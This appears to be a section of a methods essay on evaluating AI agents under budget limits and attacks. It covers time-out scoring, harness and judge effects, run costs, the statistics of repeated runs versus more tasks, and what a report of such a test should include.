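Cutting off a run can hide what an agent is able to do. *EcoAgent-Bench* counts a task as solved only if the answer is correct, the agent has consulted the necessary evidence and the cost has stayed within the budget. That rule is right for a customer with a fixed budget, but a failure under it doesn't show that the agent lacked the ability. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asks agents to build a cheap program that does a job as well as the language model behind the agent. It took all 21 runs that had been stopped by its limit of 5 million tokens and reran them without the limit. Some results improved a lot, but most agents still fell short of the underlying model. In one run, a tool had cut off a file at 50 kilobytes, which no increase in the token budget would have fixed.

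Evaluators need to decide how to score time-outs before the test begins. Suppose 40 of 200 attacked runs time out and 120 of the other 160 succeed. The success rate is 60% if time-outs count as failures and 75% if they are discarded. Discarding them overstates the model's robustness if the attack caused the delays, while counting them as failures understates it if the cause was a problem with the provider's service. Mixing stressed and unstressed runs in the same queue helps, because an outage should then affect both. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, ran its baseline alongside each new version in this way.

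The harness can affect results as much as the model does. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. Using the same harness for every model removes this source of variation, but the harness may suit some models better than others. Xu and colleagues ran all ten of their models in Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models.

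A judge's errors can distort the measured difference between conditions. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A true fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% then appears as a fall from 77% to 59%, or 18 points instead of 20. If the judge instead rejects 15% of correct answers in the stressed condition, perhaps because they look unusual, the stressed score drops to 53% and the measured fall grows to 24 points. People therefore need to check a sample of verdicts from every condition. In the ServiceNow study, GPT-4.1 wrote the test data, judged the replies and was also one of the models tested, finishing second.

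Developers may also train on a published stress test, deliberately or by accident. A review cited by Hugging Face found that seven of 17 agent benchmarks had no hidden tasks. A stress test should hide some types of stress as well as some tasks, because a model could otherwise learn to cope with the particular alterations it was trained on.

Another useful check is to run an agent that does nothing. Hugging Face reports that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. Its score would presumably stay the same under any limit or attack, so it would look perfectly resilient.

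If a test includes only tasks that the model has already solved, its score will tend to fall on the next run even without limits or attacks. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The evaluator runs them once, keeps the 60 or so that the model solved, and records a baseline of 100%. Running those tasks again under identical conditions would give about 60%. Luo and colleagues selected cases in a milder way, keeping 85 of 107 after checking that at least one of their five models could diagnose each one. If the same conversations also supplied their published baseline, it is somewhat too high. Using separate runs to choose the tasks and measure the baseline would avoid the problem.

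### What the runs cost

A test with four budgets and three levels of attack, one of which is no attack, has 12 conditions. Running each of 200 tasks five times in every condition takes 12,000 runs per model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 each, according to Hugging Face. At that price, the test would cost about $22,000 per model.

Costs vary widely around the average. On a set of 50 software faults, the cheapest configuration on the leaderboard cost $4 and the most expensive cost $1,600, or 8 cents and $32 per fault. At those prices, the 12,000 runs would cost between about $1,000 and $384,000.

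A persistent attacker makes the test more expensive. If the strongest level of attack allows ten attempts per run and each attempt needs a fresh run of the agent, that level could take 40,000 runs instead of 4,000. The whole test would then take up to 48,000 runs and cost about $88,000, not including the attacker's own computing.

If the model isn't told its limit, evaluators can score one long run at every cap, as in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, instead of running the model again for each one. This would reduce the 12,000 runs to 3,000 long ones.

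An evaluator can also run fewer conditions by first testing each stress alone, which takes six of the 12, and then choosing which combinations to add. Luo and colleagues did this, combining only the most severe behaviours. This method can miss stresses that do harm only in combination.

### More runs or more tasks?

Running the same 200 tasks five times gives 1,000 results, but not the precision of 1,000 tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, explain this by splitting the uncertainty in a score into two parts. With *N* tasks and *R* runs of each,

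variance of the score = (*σ*² + *w*/*R*) / *N*,

where *σ*² measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and *w* measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second part. More tasks shrink both.

The second part is often small. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found that, on average, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of them. For the median model, *w* was about a third of *σ*², so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14%. The table applies that ratio to an invented model that solves half of all tasks.

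| Design | Runs per condition | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 200 tasks, five runs each | 1,000 | ±6.2 points |
| 200 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | ±6.0 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

An evaluator who treated the five runs of each task as independent would report ±3.1 points for the second design, half the correct margin. With correct margins, Zhou and colleagues could not tell apart 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their own ranking. Their problems came from one programming website and their setting had little randomness, so repeated runs may be more useful elsewhere. But the coding agents in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* were similarly consistent. All eight baseline runs had the same result on 93 of 128 tasks, 83 of which were never solved.

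Repeats help more when comparing two conditions on the same tasks, because differences in difficulty between tasks then largely cancel out. In the invented example, going from one run to five narrows the margin on the difference between two conditions from ±4.9 to ±2.2 points. That margin applies only to those 200 tasks. An interaction compares four conditions, so its margin is wider, at ±3.1 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

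New tasks cost money to write and check, which is a reason to reuse the old ones. Zhou and colleagues calculate the most economical number of runs as

*R* = √((*w*/*σ*²) × (cost of a task / cost of a run)).

If a task costs $100 and a run costs $1.84, the formula gives about four runs per task. But in a test with 12 conditions, each repeat of a task takes 12 runs and costs $22, so the formula gives only one repeat. Zhou and colleagues recommend at least two so that the evaluator can measure how much the results vary. Running 200 tasks five times in each condition would cost about $42,000, including the cost of the tasks. For the same money, the evaluator could run 292 tasks twice in each condition, which would reduce the margin of error for each condition from ±6.2 to ±5.4 points.

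*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) argues for concentrating runs on the tasks most likely to reveal serious failures, rather than giving every task the same number. This is a sensible way to find faults before a release, but the raw failure rate will be too high because the evaluator has chosen tasks where failure is likely.

### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a combined test or repeat it.

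- **The question and the definition of success**, including whether one success is enough or every run must succeed.
- **The system:** the model's version and effort setting, the harness, the date, and any filter or second model that answered some of the requests.
- **The model's budget:** the unit, which tokens count, whether the model knew the limit, what happened when it reached the limit, and how much it actually used.
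- **The attacker's budget:** the number of attempts, the access to the model, any practice or training beforehand, and whether the attack adapted to the defence.
- **The score in every condition**, with the unstressed score, the number of runs, and separate figures for completed tasks and successful attacks.
- **The rule for judging an interaction**, adding or multiplying, chosen before the test.
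- **The tasks:** how many there were, how the evaluator chose them, how many times each one ran, and a margin of error that treats the task, not the run, as the unit.
- **Runs without a normal ending:** the number truncated, timed out, missing or unreadable in each condition, and how each affected the score.
- **The judge's errors** in each condition, measured against people or a program.
- **The total cost and the record of each run**, so that the next group can spend its money on new stresses instead of paying for the same baseline again.
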